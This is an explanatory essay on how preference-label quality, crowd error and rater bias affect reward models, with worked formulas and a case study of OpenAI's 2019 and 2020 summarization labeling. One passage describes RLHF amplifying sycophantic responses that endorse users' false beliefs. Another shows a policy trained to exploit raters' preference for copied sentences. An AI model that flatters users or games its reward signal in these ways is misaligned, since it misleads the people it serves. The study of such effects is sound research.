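# Small curated preference datasets and large crowd-labeled datasets for training reward models

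## What reward models learn from preference labels, and what label quality means

Developers of AI chatbots have no formula for a good answer, so they show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model takes a request (the prompt) and an answer (the response) and returns a score. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, or to select among its outputs. When the judgments come from people, the training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A preference label is one judgment, by one person or one model, of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better.

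Developers can buy many cheap preference labels from crowd annotators, paid raters who need no subject expertise. They can also buy fewer labels and take more care over each, perhaps by hiring specialist annotators, who qualify through a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in a language. A common claim is that a small, carefully labeled dataset can train a better reward model than a much larger crowd-labeled one. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) stress that their dataset from the chip company NVIDIA has only ten thousand response pairs, "an order of magnitude fewer than existing preference datasets". There is little public evidence on this, because companies keep most of their labels private. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how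 its makers collected it.

Researchers now treat the claim as established. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model for computer programs and justify their choice of data by saying that prior work shows "a relatively small but carefully curated dataset can suffice" for a strong reward model. They cite *LIMO*, in which Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to imitate worked solutions to 817 mathematics problems. The model then solved 57.1% of the problems on AIME, a hard competition. *LIMO* involved no preference labels or reward model. The 817 problems were also picked from tens of millions, so even this small dataset required a very large search.

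CodeScaler's own data do not supply the missing evidence. Its 52,574 original preference pairs came from automatic tests, with a program that passes every test for its problem counted as better than one that fails any. Zhu and colleagues also started from a finished reward model with leading benchmark scores, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, so their results cannot show how few labels a reward model needs from the beginning. In one comparison that bears on label quality, a reward model trained on problems with verified tests produced better policies than one trained on problems with tests written by a language model (for example, 30.75 against 28.19 on the benchmark CodeContests). But the two collections contain different problems as well as different tests, and either could explain the difference in scores.

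### From a comparison to a trained policy

A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, usually from language models, and picks the one they prefer. In many labeling interfaces, the rater also marks how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers often reduce this to a plain A or B before training. The label is relative, and Lambert points out that a model can still learn from it when all the responses are wrong and the rater picks the least wrong one.

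Reinforcement learning, the method that adjusts the policy, needs a number for each response, and a comparison is not a number. It also needs far more judgments than people could supply while training runs. The reward model solves both problems, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, explain: it turns comparisons into scores and then stands in for the raters on responses they never saw. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

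P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher and 88% if A scores 2 points higher. The Bradley-Terry loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. When A is ahead by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 for a label preferring A and 1.31 for a label preferring B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all labels.

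If 73% of raters prefer response A, the loss is smallest when A scores about 1 point higher than the alternative. The reward model therefore learns how often raters choose a kind of response, regardless of whether their reasons are good. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. As Wang and colleagues note, the model's scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

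Training then uses the scores to adjust the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version in which training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to sum to one. β sets how strongly training favors high scores. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With either method, the reward model has to judge responses far from its training data. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that the labeled prompts and responses are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that reward models often misjudge the rest.

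### Five things that people call quality

"High-quality preference data" can mean at least five different things, and a dataset can be strong on one and weak on another.

Rater accuracy is the simplest measure of label quality. When a prompt has a right answer, such as a working program or a correct date, accuracy is how often the rater picks the better response. Measuring it requires a reference more reliable than the rater, which many prompts lack.

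Consistency between raters is much easier to measure, which is why papers report it so often. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two raters choose the same response. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people who choose by tossing coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang and colleagues use quadratic weights, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. None of these figures measures correctness. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) illustrates the difference with someone who tries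 to measure height with a bathroom scale. Repeated weighing makes the reading more reliable but doesn't make it a measure of height.

A careful, consistent rater can also answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will give the same answers next month, so no consistency check will reveal the mismatch. Label quality in this sense means how well the labels match the researchers' intent, which depends on the instructions as much as on the rater.

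Some of what is called label quality is really the quality of the prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues sorted candidate prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, gave extra weight to the most complex prompts, and took responses from several generations of models. Even a perfect rater could not have added that variety afterwards. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in most of the public datasets it examined, better prompts were associated with higher scores for the preferred responses. But those scores came from another reward model, so the finding is weaker evidence than human judgments would be. Lambert adds that labels tend to be most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, an advantage that a dataset loses as models change.

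Finally, labels differ in how much information they carry. A bare "A is better" carries less than a rating on several attributes, a statement of how much better A is, or a written reason. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested two signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison. Treating agreement among the four raters as a sign of a strong preference raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Raters' response times, which are much cheaper to collect, were of little use, so the richer labels here required paying for four judgments of every pair.

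### Random and systematic error

When raters disagree, collecting more labels corrects only some kinds of error. It works for random errors, which differ from rater to rater and average out as labels accumulate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Judgments of "slightly better" were especially unstable. A rater who switches preference on a close pair adds noise, but other raters' errors will fall on other pairs and in other directions.

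Systematic label error consists of mistakes that raters share, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer either assertively or cautiously and asked crowd annotators to mark factual errors. The researchers carefully labeled a subset of 300 examples themselves for comparison, though they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. The crowd annotators missed errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because in a companion experiment with similar recruitment, raters marked down deliberately mismatched answers more than 97% of the time and agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure). A developer who hired ten times as many such raters would get the same bias toward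 confident answers, with a smaller margin of error around it.

Whether labeling errors are random or systematic can matter more than the overall agreement figure. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) tested this by corrupting the labels of an artificial dataset and training a small neural network on them. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at very low kappa. When the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned the overuse, and its test results were inflated because the test labels contained the same error. If the underlying pattern was weak, this could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers in the field took as a guarantee of sound data. The network chose among five categories and was not a reward model, but the same mechanism applies because a reward model also learns whatever predicts its labels.

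Training a policy then enlarges the shared error. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses endorse a user's false belief, and those responses score 1 point higher than all the others because raters like agreement. Under the formula Shapira and colleagues use, the share of such responses rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2.

Real data contain a mix of the two kinds of error. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that visitors to a French government site for comparing chatbots may vote without reading both responses properly, and may judge by length, tone or formatting instead. Because hasty readers rely on the same cues, their errors are not random. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of harm, where dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, a larger shift than one would expect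 if those raters had erred at random. Some disagreements are not errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, separates mistakes from cases where two answers suit different users, such as a detailed reply that one person values and another finds too long.

### Expertise, supervision and filtering

When a dataset turns out well, its makers tend to credit "careful annotation", which can cover three separate decisions. The first is whom to hire, including whether they know the subject. The second is how to support and check their work, through training, worked examples, answers to questions about unclear cases, and review by a second person. The third is which labels to discard after they have been collected.

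HelpSteer2 combined close supervision with raters who were not specialists. About 1,000 people in the United States rated responses through the data company Scale AI. They lacked programming expertise, so the researchers removed prompts that contained code. At least three people rated each response, the team clarified its guidelines as difficult cases came up, and every annotation went through at least two human reviews. Filtering removed about half of all annotations from the final dataset. The labels' usefulness did not come from specialist knowledge, so HelpSteer2 is not evidence that experts are worth their price.

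*Omni-Reward* (2025) combines the three. A small group of PhD students labeled the data under procedures meant to keep them consistent, and the team removed 38% of the samples, 15% because the raters could not agree on a preferred output. The paper attributes the "high quality" of the result to its procedures collectively. That may well be true, but readers cannot tell whether ordinary raters would have done as well under the same rules.

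Filtering by agreement needs particular caution because it automatically raises the agreement figure without removing errors that all the raters share. It also changes which questions remain in the dataset, since close and contested pairs are the most likely to be removed. Wang and colleagues set a tolerant threshold partly for this reason, reasoning that raters may differ in taste even when they understand the task.

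### What a reward-model benchmark measures

Most comparisons of datasets report a benchmark score. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe that RLHF separates reward learning from policy training, which has the advantage of letting researchers evaluate the reward model in isolation. Reward-model benchmarks do this with pairs of responses for which the builders have already decided which response is better. RewardBench, in the version that Wang and colleagues used, has 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model is right when it scores the chosen response higher, by any margin, so random guessing would get about 50%. The overall score is the mean of the accuracies in four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench and JudgeBench use the same principle.

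On RM-Bench, CodeScaler chose correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the Skywork model it started from. These figures measure agreement with the benchmark's answer key on the benchmark's prompts, not whether a policy trained on the reward model's scores improves.

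## How many noisy labels are worth one accurate label

If labeling errors are random, a developer can make up for them by buying more labels. About three labels from a rater who is right 80% of the time replace one label from a rater who is always right. This estimate assumes that raters err independently and equally often on every pair. Real preference data violate both assumptions, sometimes so badly that no number of cheap labels can make up for the errors.

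### The cost of random errors

Take a large set of similar comparisons, such as a concise summary against a repetitive one, and let q be the share in which an accurate rater would choose the concise summary. Now suppose that raters make random mistakes: whichever response is the right choice, they pick the other one with probability e. The share of labels favoring the concise summary is then

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = (1 − 2e)q + e

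Label errors multiply a split's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, where e is the raters' error rate, so an even split stays even. If accurate raters would choose the concise summary in 60% of comparisons, raters with an error rate of 0.2 choose it in 56%. The reward model then has to be trained to detect a lead of 6 points over an even split instead of 10.

Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many labels. If random errors flip a fraction e of the labels, the lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, and detecting it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

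| Error rate e | Share of signal left, 1 − 2e | Noisy labels per accurate label, q near 0.5 | Noisy labels per accurate label, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 68 |

The number of noisy labels needed to match one accurate label rises slowly with the error rate at first, then very fast. At an error rate of 0.5 the labels are random, so adding more doesn't help. The last column shows that the simple rule gives the minimum number needed. More are needed when accurate raters would nearly always make the same choice, because their labels vary little, so mistakes add most of the variation as well as weakening the signal.

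Random errors slow learning, but as long as e is below one half, the response that accurate raters favor still gets most of the labels. That is often enough, because a reward model used to pick the best output only needs to rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes this argument about ranking. Errors do shrink the gaps between scores, however. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2 points. With an error rate of 0.2, raters show only a 74% preference, and the gap falls to 1.0.

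Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, arrive at the same factor by proof. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, and they correct its loss for random mistakes. If L is the loss for the label that the rater gave and L′ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

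The corrected loss, averaged over the labeling mistakes, equals the loss on accurate labels. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the corrected method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to guarantee a policy of a given quality as ordinary DPO needs with accurate ones. The proof covers a simplified class of policies and assumes that the developer knows e. It also compares two upper bounds, which show how many labels are enough but not how many are necessary. The correction also applies to the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model.

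### From agreement to accuracy

Developers rarely know e, because they have no answer key. They do know how often their raters agree. If two raters are each right with probability a and err independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, since there are only two responses to choose from:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that the people who compared summaries for OpenAI agreed with each other 72% of the time. Solving the equation for 72% agreement gives an accuracy of about 83%, or an error rate of 0.17. At that rate, about 2.3 labels are worth one accurate label.

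Rearranging the equation shows that (1 − 2e)² equals twice the agreement rate, minus one, which is 0.44 here. When chance agreement is 50%, this is also Cohen's kappa. Under these assumptions, a label from raters with a kappa of 0.44 is therefore worth 0.44 of an accurate label.

The OpenAI data allow a rough check. If three raters are each 83% accurate, all three are right on 57.5% of pairs and exactly two on another 34.9%, so their majority is right on about 92%. The majority should then agree with an equally accurate researcher on about 78% of pairs (0.92 × 0.83, plus 0.08 × 0.17 for when both are wrong). Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%, up from 72% for a single labeler.

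The rise to 77% under a majority vote is evidence that some of the labelers' errors cancel out. If 44% of pairs were obvious to everyone and labels for the rest were coin tosses, raters would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote would agree with the researcher no more often than a single labeler does.

The 83% measures how close a labeler comes to the group's common view. It is not evidence that the researchers were right, because this calculation counts any mistake that labelers and researchers share as a correct answer.

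### Three labels on one pair or one label on each of three

Suppose a developer can afford three more labels from raters who are 83% accurate. If each label goes to a different pair, the three are worth 3 × 0.44, or 1.32 accurate labels. If all three go to the same pair and are combined by majority vote, they produce one label that is 92% accurate, which is worth (2 × 0.923 − 1)², or 0.72. Spreading them out therefore yields about 1.8 times as much information. Recording which votes split two to one only raises 0.72 to 0.75. OpenAI's practice fits this calculation. Stiennon and colleagues knew that voting made labels more reliable, but they usually collected one label per comparison to get through more comparisons.

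*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for image classification. Its bound on a classifier's error implies that, with a fixed budget and plenty of unlabeled images, labeling each image once is best if workers are at least 82.5% accurate. The accuracy inferred for OpenAI's labelers is just above that threshold, but the threshold may not carry over exactly to preferences.

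In one simulation by Khetan and colleagues, only a fifth of the workers were reliable and the others guessed, yet labeling as many images as possible once gave the lowest error. This result depended on their algorithm, which estimates each worker's reliability by checking the labels against the predictions of the model in training, then gives unreliable workers less weight. With an older method that judges workers only by comparing them with one another, five labels per image worked better than one. Single labeling was also best on real crowd annotations of photographs, with a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations.

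New items can cost money to obtain. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) counts this cost separately from the cost of labeling, and including it can make several labels per item a better buy than single labels on more items. If a new prompt with two responses costs c times as much as a label, a pair with one label costs c + 1 and is worth 0.44, while a pair with three labels costs c + 3 and is worth 0.72. Three labels per pair are therefore the better buy once c exceeds about 2.1. Language models write responses cheaply, so a developer with a large stock of prompts will usually do better with single labels, but one who pays professionals to write difficult prompts may do better with three.

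Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 ordinary classification datasets, with simulated labels that were right 60% of the time and new items that cost three times as much as a label. Five labels per item gave better results than one on 11 datasets and equal results on the other. Repeated labeling could be more useful than adding items even when new items were free. With 60% label accuracy and a starting set of 100 mushrooms to classify, relabeling those 100 improved the classifier more than adding new ones did, but with 80% accuracy and 50 starting examples, adding new items helped more.

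The calculation above doesn't predict that first result. The calculation assumes that a model averages out mistakes across similar items as efficiently as a vote does within one item, and the decision trees in these experiments probably didn't. How efficiently a large neural reward model does this has to be tested.

Developers can also collect extra labels for only some items. When Sheng and colleagues directed extra labels to items where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly. Voting helps little when one rater is clearly better than the others. By their formula, a majority vote of three raters with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% is right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater alone.

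The calculation is different for evaluation labels. A perfect reward model, graded against labels that are 83% accurate, would score only 83%. Using the majority vote of three raters would raise that score to 92%, so repeat labeling is worth paying for when the goal is to measure a model's true accuracy or publish a trustworthy answer for each pair.

Noisy labels can still show which of two models is better. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the models' own errors, reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% would score about 70% and 67% against the same noisy labels, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to pick the better of two binary classifiers on a fixed budget is to label more items once each rather than fewer items several times.

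### When raters share an error

All of these results depend on errors canceling out, as does the usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues show that the model follows if each annotator misjudges the responses by a random amount, independent of the other annotators' errors. Sheng and colleagues also assume independent errors in their analysis, though they say to expect correlated errors from real labelers.

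The assumption fails when crowd annotators favor confident answers, as described earlier. If a cautious answer deserves to score 0.5 points higher than a confident one, accurate raters, who still differ in taste, would choose the cautious answer 62% of the time. Raters who all add 1 point for a confident tone would choose it 38% of the time. Collecting more labels from the biased raters would measure that 38% more precisely, to within about 10 percentage points after 100 labels and about 1 after 10,000, but would not move the estimate toward 62%. A single accurate label would favor the cautious answer 62% of the time, while the majority of 10,000 biased labels would almost never favor it, so no number of these biased labels is worth one accurate label.

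Majority voting makes the labels on such pairs less accurate. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three raters is right 35% of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25%. The voted label also looks more authoritative than the individual labels.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) suggests that the number of noisy labels worth one accurate label can change as a dataset grows. The paper reports results from five multiple-choice datasets turned into yes-or-no classification tasks, with high-quality labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and roughly $1,000, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024.

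The best purchase changes with the budget, so ten weak labels are not always worth the same number of good ones. Errors that do not average out would explain this, because each extra weak label would then add less than the one before. A small budget may also buy too few good labels to teach the model the task at all. The tasks did not involve preferences, so the dollar thresholds are weak evidence about reward models.

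### When some pairs are harder than others

Raters make more mistakes on hard pairs, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose half of a dataset consists of easy pairs, on which raters are 95% accurate, and half of hard pairs, on which they are 63% accurate. Two raters would agree about 72% of the time, as OpenAI's labelers did, but their average accuracy would be 79%, not 83%. One accurate label would be worth 1.2 ordinary labels on the easy pairs and about 15 on the hard ones. A developer who applied the average rate of 2.3 would buy far too few labels for the hard pairs, which are often the ones that matter for improving a strong model.

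The check against OpenAI's data cannot distinguish this mixture of easy and hard pairs from uniform errors. A majority of three labelers should agree with a researcher 75% of the time under the mixture and 78% under uniform errors. The observed rate was 77%, and the agreement figures for which Stiennon and colleagues give margins are uncertain by 2 to 4 points. Difficulty clearly did vary, since agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. If labelers and researchers were equally accurate in each case, a label would be worth 0.3 of an accurate one at the bottom of that range and 0.7 at the top.

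*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each item x its own error rate, e(x), in its theory of reward models that learn from ratings of individual responses. The expected training loss is then the loss on the true rating, weighted by 1 − e(x), plus the loss on wrong ratings, weighted by e(x). Where e(x) is high, the training loss mostly trains the model to reproduce mistakes. The paper's bound on the model's true error includes a term proportional to the average error rate, and collecting more labels does not shrink it. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that every model's error must include that term. For instance, when mistakes are uniformly random and their rate is known, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues removes the bias.

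Pan and colleagues propose ignoring ratings during training when they conflict with the ratings of similar texts. This should remove isolated mistakes, but shared errors will probably remain, because raters who favor confident answers will do so consistently across similar texts.

Pan and colleagues also used Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, to estimate the noise in public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the samples in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2; 39% in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic; and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences drawn from Reddit. These figures are too unreliable to use as error rates in the formula, because Cleanlab can flag a legitimate minority opinion and miss an error that all the raters share. Small mistakes in e also have large effects near one half. Using the flagged rates, SHP's 355,456 samples would be worth about 700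 accurate labels and HelpSteer's 28,264 would be worth about 24,000, but an error rate of 45% instead of 48% would make each SHP label worth about five times as much.

Hard pairs are also less informative when nobody makes a mistake, because accurate raters split almost evenly on them. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of this. They measure regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response that the learned model ranks first instead of the truly best one. Their bound on regret is proportional to

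(squared error of the learned scores)^(1/(3 − 2α))

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when fewer prompts have a close contest for the best response. If more data cut the squared error to a thousandth, the bound falls to a tenth when α is 0 and to about a thirtieth when α is 0.5. As α approaches 1, it falls almost to a thousandth. The reason is that when one response is clearly better, even a rather inaccurate score still puts it first.

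Luo and colleagues take this as support for careful curation and possibly for filtering out ambiguous pairs. Their simulation is weaker support than it may seem. They trained on 16,384 artificial comparisons and turned between 10% and 80% of them into near coin tosses, and regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs. The number of comparisons stayed the same, so the experiment shows that a model learns more from a clear pair than from an ambiguous one, but not that deleting the ambiguous pairs would help. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labels their raters were less sure of made the reward model worse, as one would expect if even an uncertain label carries some information.

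The theorem also assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random variation. If raters share a bias, the same result holds for the biased reward, and clear preferences make the model learn the wrong ranking faster.

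## OpenAI's summarization experiments of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI used human preference labels to train language models to summarize text. The 2019 policy mostly copied sentences from its source. The 2020 policies paraphrased the text, and raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones. Because OpenAI supervised its raters much more closely in 2020, readers often credit the improvement to better labels. One lesson Rohin Shah (2020) drew from *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* was that "data quality becomes very important".

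The 2019 labels show signs of an error that raters shared. But OpenAI also changed the models, the timing, the question and the training data between the two papers, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

### How OpenAI gathered labels in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to summarize both news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. The model had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each kind of text, the main policy used 60,000 labels from raters at Scale AI. A rater read the text and four summaries and picked the best summary. Because 5% of the questions were answered by five raters each, the 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions.

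While the policy trained, Scale's raters judged its latest summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels so far. They did this to keep the reward model accurate on the summaries the policy was currently writing. It seems to have worked, since on 64% of Reddit posts raters preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on labels for GPT-2's original summaries.

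Continuous collection made the labels hard to check. They typically came back within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters. It then took items on which several of them agreed, mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers as test questions, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

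Test questions of this kind catch careless raters, but they miss any shortcut that the trusted raters also use. The questions all came from the original GPT-2, so they looked less and less like the real labeling tasks as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model had sometimes already trained on that person's labels.

### What the 2019 agreement figures show

To check the labels afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 questions that five raters had answered, and two of the authors answered them too. They did this for Reddit summaries and for an easier task, in which raters chose the most positive continuation of a story. Each question had four options, so people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

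| Who is compared | Reddit summaries | Positive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 46% ± 2 | 38% ± 2 |
| An author and a rater | 38% ± 5 | 44% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 61% ± 5 | 62% ± 5 |

The main text of the paper gives different figures for an author and a rater: 46% on Reddit summaries and 38% on positive continuations. The table lists these same figures for two raters, so someone probably read them off the wrong row. Nothing in the paper confirms this or rules it out.

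Which figure is right affects what the data imply about the raters' errors. Suppose the raters have the same standard as the authors but sometimes guess. A comparison between an author and a rater then involves one person who may be guessing, and a comparison between two raters involves two, so author-rater agreement should lie between the agreement of two authors and that of two raters. If raters guess equally often on every question, the amount by which author-rater agreement exceeds 25% should be the geometric mean of the amounts by which the other two figures exceed it.

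For positive continuations, this rule predicts 47% agreement, close to the 44% in the table. For Reddit summaries, it predicts about 52%, but authors and raters agreed only 38% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 46% of the time, and their agreement with the authors should not fall below that, even if they guessed far more on some posts than on others. The lower figure suggests that the raters shared a standard that differed from the authors'.

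The evidence is weak, though, because the gap between 46% and 38% is only about one and a half times its margin of error, and the gap disappears if the main text is right.

### The preference for copied sentences

The raters' choices are stronger evidence of a shared error than their rate of agreement. After training, 71% of the sentences in the policy's Reddit summaries were copied whole from the post, and 98% of those in its news summaries were copied whole from the article. Ziegler and colleagues had three raters compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones on 1,024 texts of each kind. The majority preferred the policy's summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

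Raters also liked copied text when no training was involved. The first three sentences of the source, used as a summary, beat the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also beat the trained policy slightly, by 55% to 45% on Reddit, although the policy tended to skip uninformative openings such as "hi" and "hello". The researchers disagreed with these choices, writing in OpenAI's 2019 post that they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

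If the researchers were right, random mistakes could not have produced this disagreement, because they can at most reduce a majority to an even split. For 96% of the vote to go to the other side, the raters must have leaned the same way, and with 1,024 posts the margin of error is only about one point. This argument doesn't depend on the disputed row of the agreement table.

OpenAI explains that raters wanted to work quickly and followed a simple rule: "if the summary copies, then select it." Copied text is easy to spot and nearly always true to its source, while checking a paraphrase takes careful reading. OpenAI had told raters to mark down information that was not in the post and had not discouraged copying, so its instructions were partly at fault. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and training reinforced this because the copied summaries tended to be accurate.

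The raters' preference for the copying policy was partly reasonable. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 of the copying policy's summaries contained only statements that the post supported, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters preferred the copying policy to that model on 97% of posts, and many of them may have preferred true summaries to false ones.

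The comparison with human-written summaries is harder to excuse on grounds of accuracy, but it also has weaknesses. The policy's summaries were between 55 and 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while Reddit users could write at any length. Some of the human-written summaries were very bad, including one that reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The researchers also did not report how often they themselves preferred the human-written version.

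The later paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, weakens the case further for news articles. Their own carefully supervised raters also scored the first three sentences of an article above the human-written summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the summary, but they still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length.

The researchers then read the 20 cases with the widest gaps and mostly agreed with the raters. In 13 cases, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. This is probably because the news sites had written these summaries as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline. The 2019 raters may therefore have been right about many of the news articles. For Reddit posts, a shared bias toward copying is still the best explanation, though length and poor human-written summaries probably account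 for some of the 96%.

### Where 5,000 labels were enough

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to continue passages from novels. Raters chose the most positive continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in another. With 5,000 labels, the trained model beat the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for positivity and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made almost no difference, since the 5,000-label model still won 48% of comparisons against the 20,000-label model for positivity and 47% for description. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 labels.

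Raters agreed less often on positive continuations (38%) than on Reddit summaries (46%), yet the positivity task needed far fewer labels. Agreement rates poorly predicted which labels would train a good policy. The agreement rate for positive continuations was consistent with random guessing, while raters' preference for copied sentences was a systematic error.

Another possible reason is the difficulty of the task. GPT-2 had probably learned to recognize a cheerful sentence before it saw any labels, whereas judging a summary requires comparing it with a long text. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also used one training run for each number of labels, and the paper gives no error bars because its authors could not estimate how much results vary between runs.

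The summarization results are also hard to interpret because each comes from a single training run. On Reddit posts, raters preferred the 60,000-label policy to the 15,000-label policy 79% of the time, but they preferred the 30,000-label policy to the 60,000-label policy 60% of the time. On news articles, the 15,000-label policy narrowly beat the 60,000-label policy. The 2019 paper is therefore poor evidence on whether more summarization labels help.

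### How OpenAI supervised its raters in 2020

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that poor data quality had probably limited their results, and that continuous collection had made it worse. A year later, many of the same researchers rebuilt the labeling process. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the blog post for the new paper, OpenAI wrote that the earlier raters "often gave high ratings to summaries we thought were average".

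Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters, discussed the cases where they disagreed, and wrote instructions for a larger group. OpenAI then hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, one of which was again Scale. It paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had less reason to hurry.

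New contractors went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the contractors who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

In the main work, a contractor first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post would miss. The contractor then read the post, chose between two summaries, and rated their confidence in the choice on a nine-point scale.

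Between 10% and 20% of each contractor's comparisons came from a pool that others also judged. OpenAI used these shared items to measure agreement and showed contractors where they disagreed. The researchers also judged items occasionally to see how closely each contractor agreed with them. Contractors could ask questions and discuss hard cases in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and one-on-one video calls. OpenAI kept its good contractors for the whole project and dismissed the worst performers.

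These steps address weaknesses of the 2019 experiments. Scale's test questions had rewarded freelancers for matching other raters, whereas OpenAI trained and selected its contractors to match the researchers. A high agreement rate between contractors and researchers is therefore partly a result of selection. It shows that the contractors applied the researchers' idea of a good summary, but any gap in that idea would carry over to the labels.

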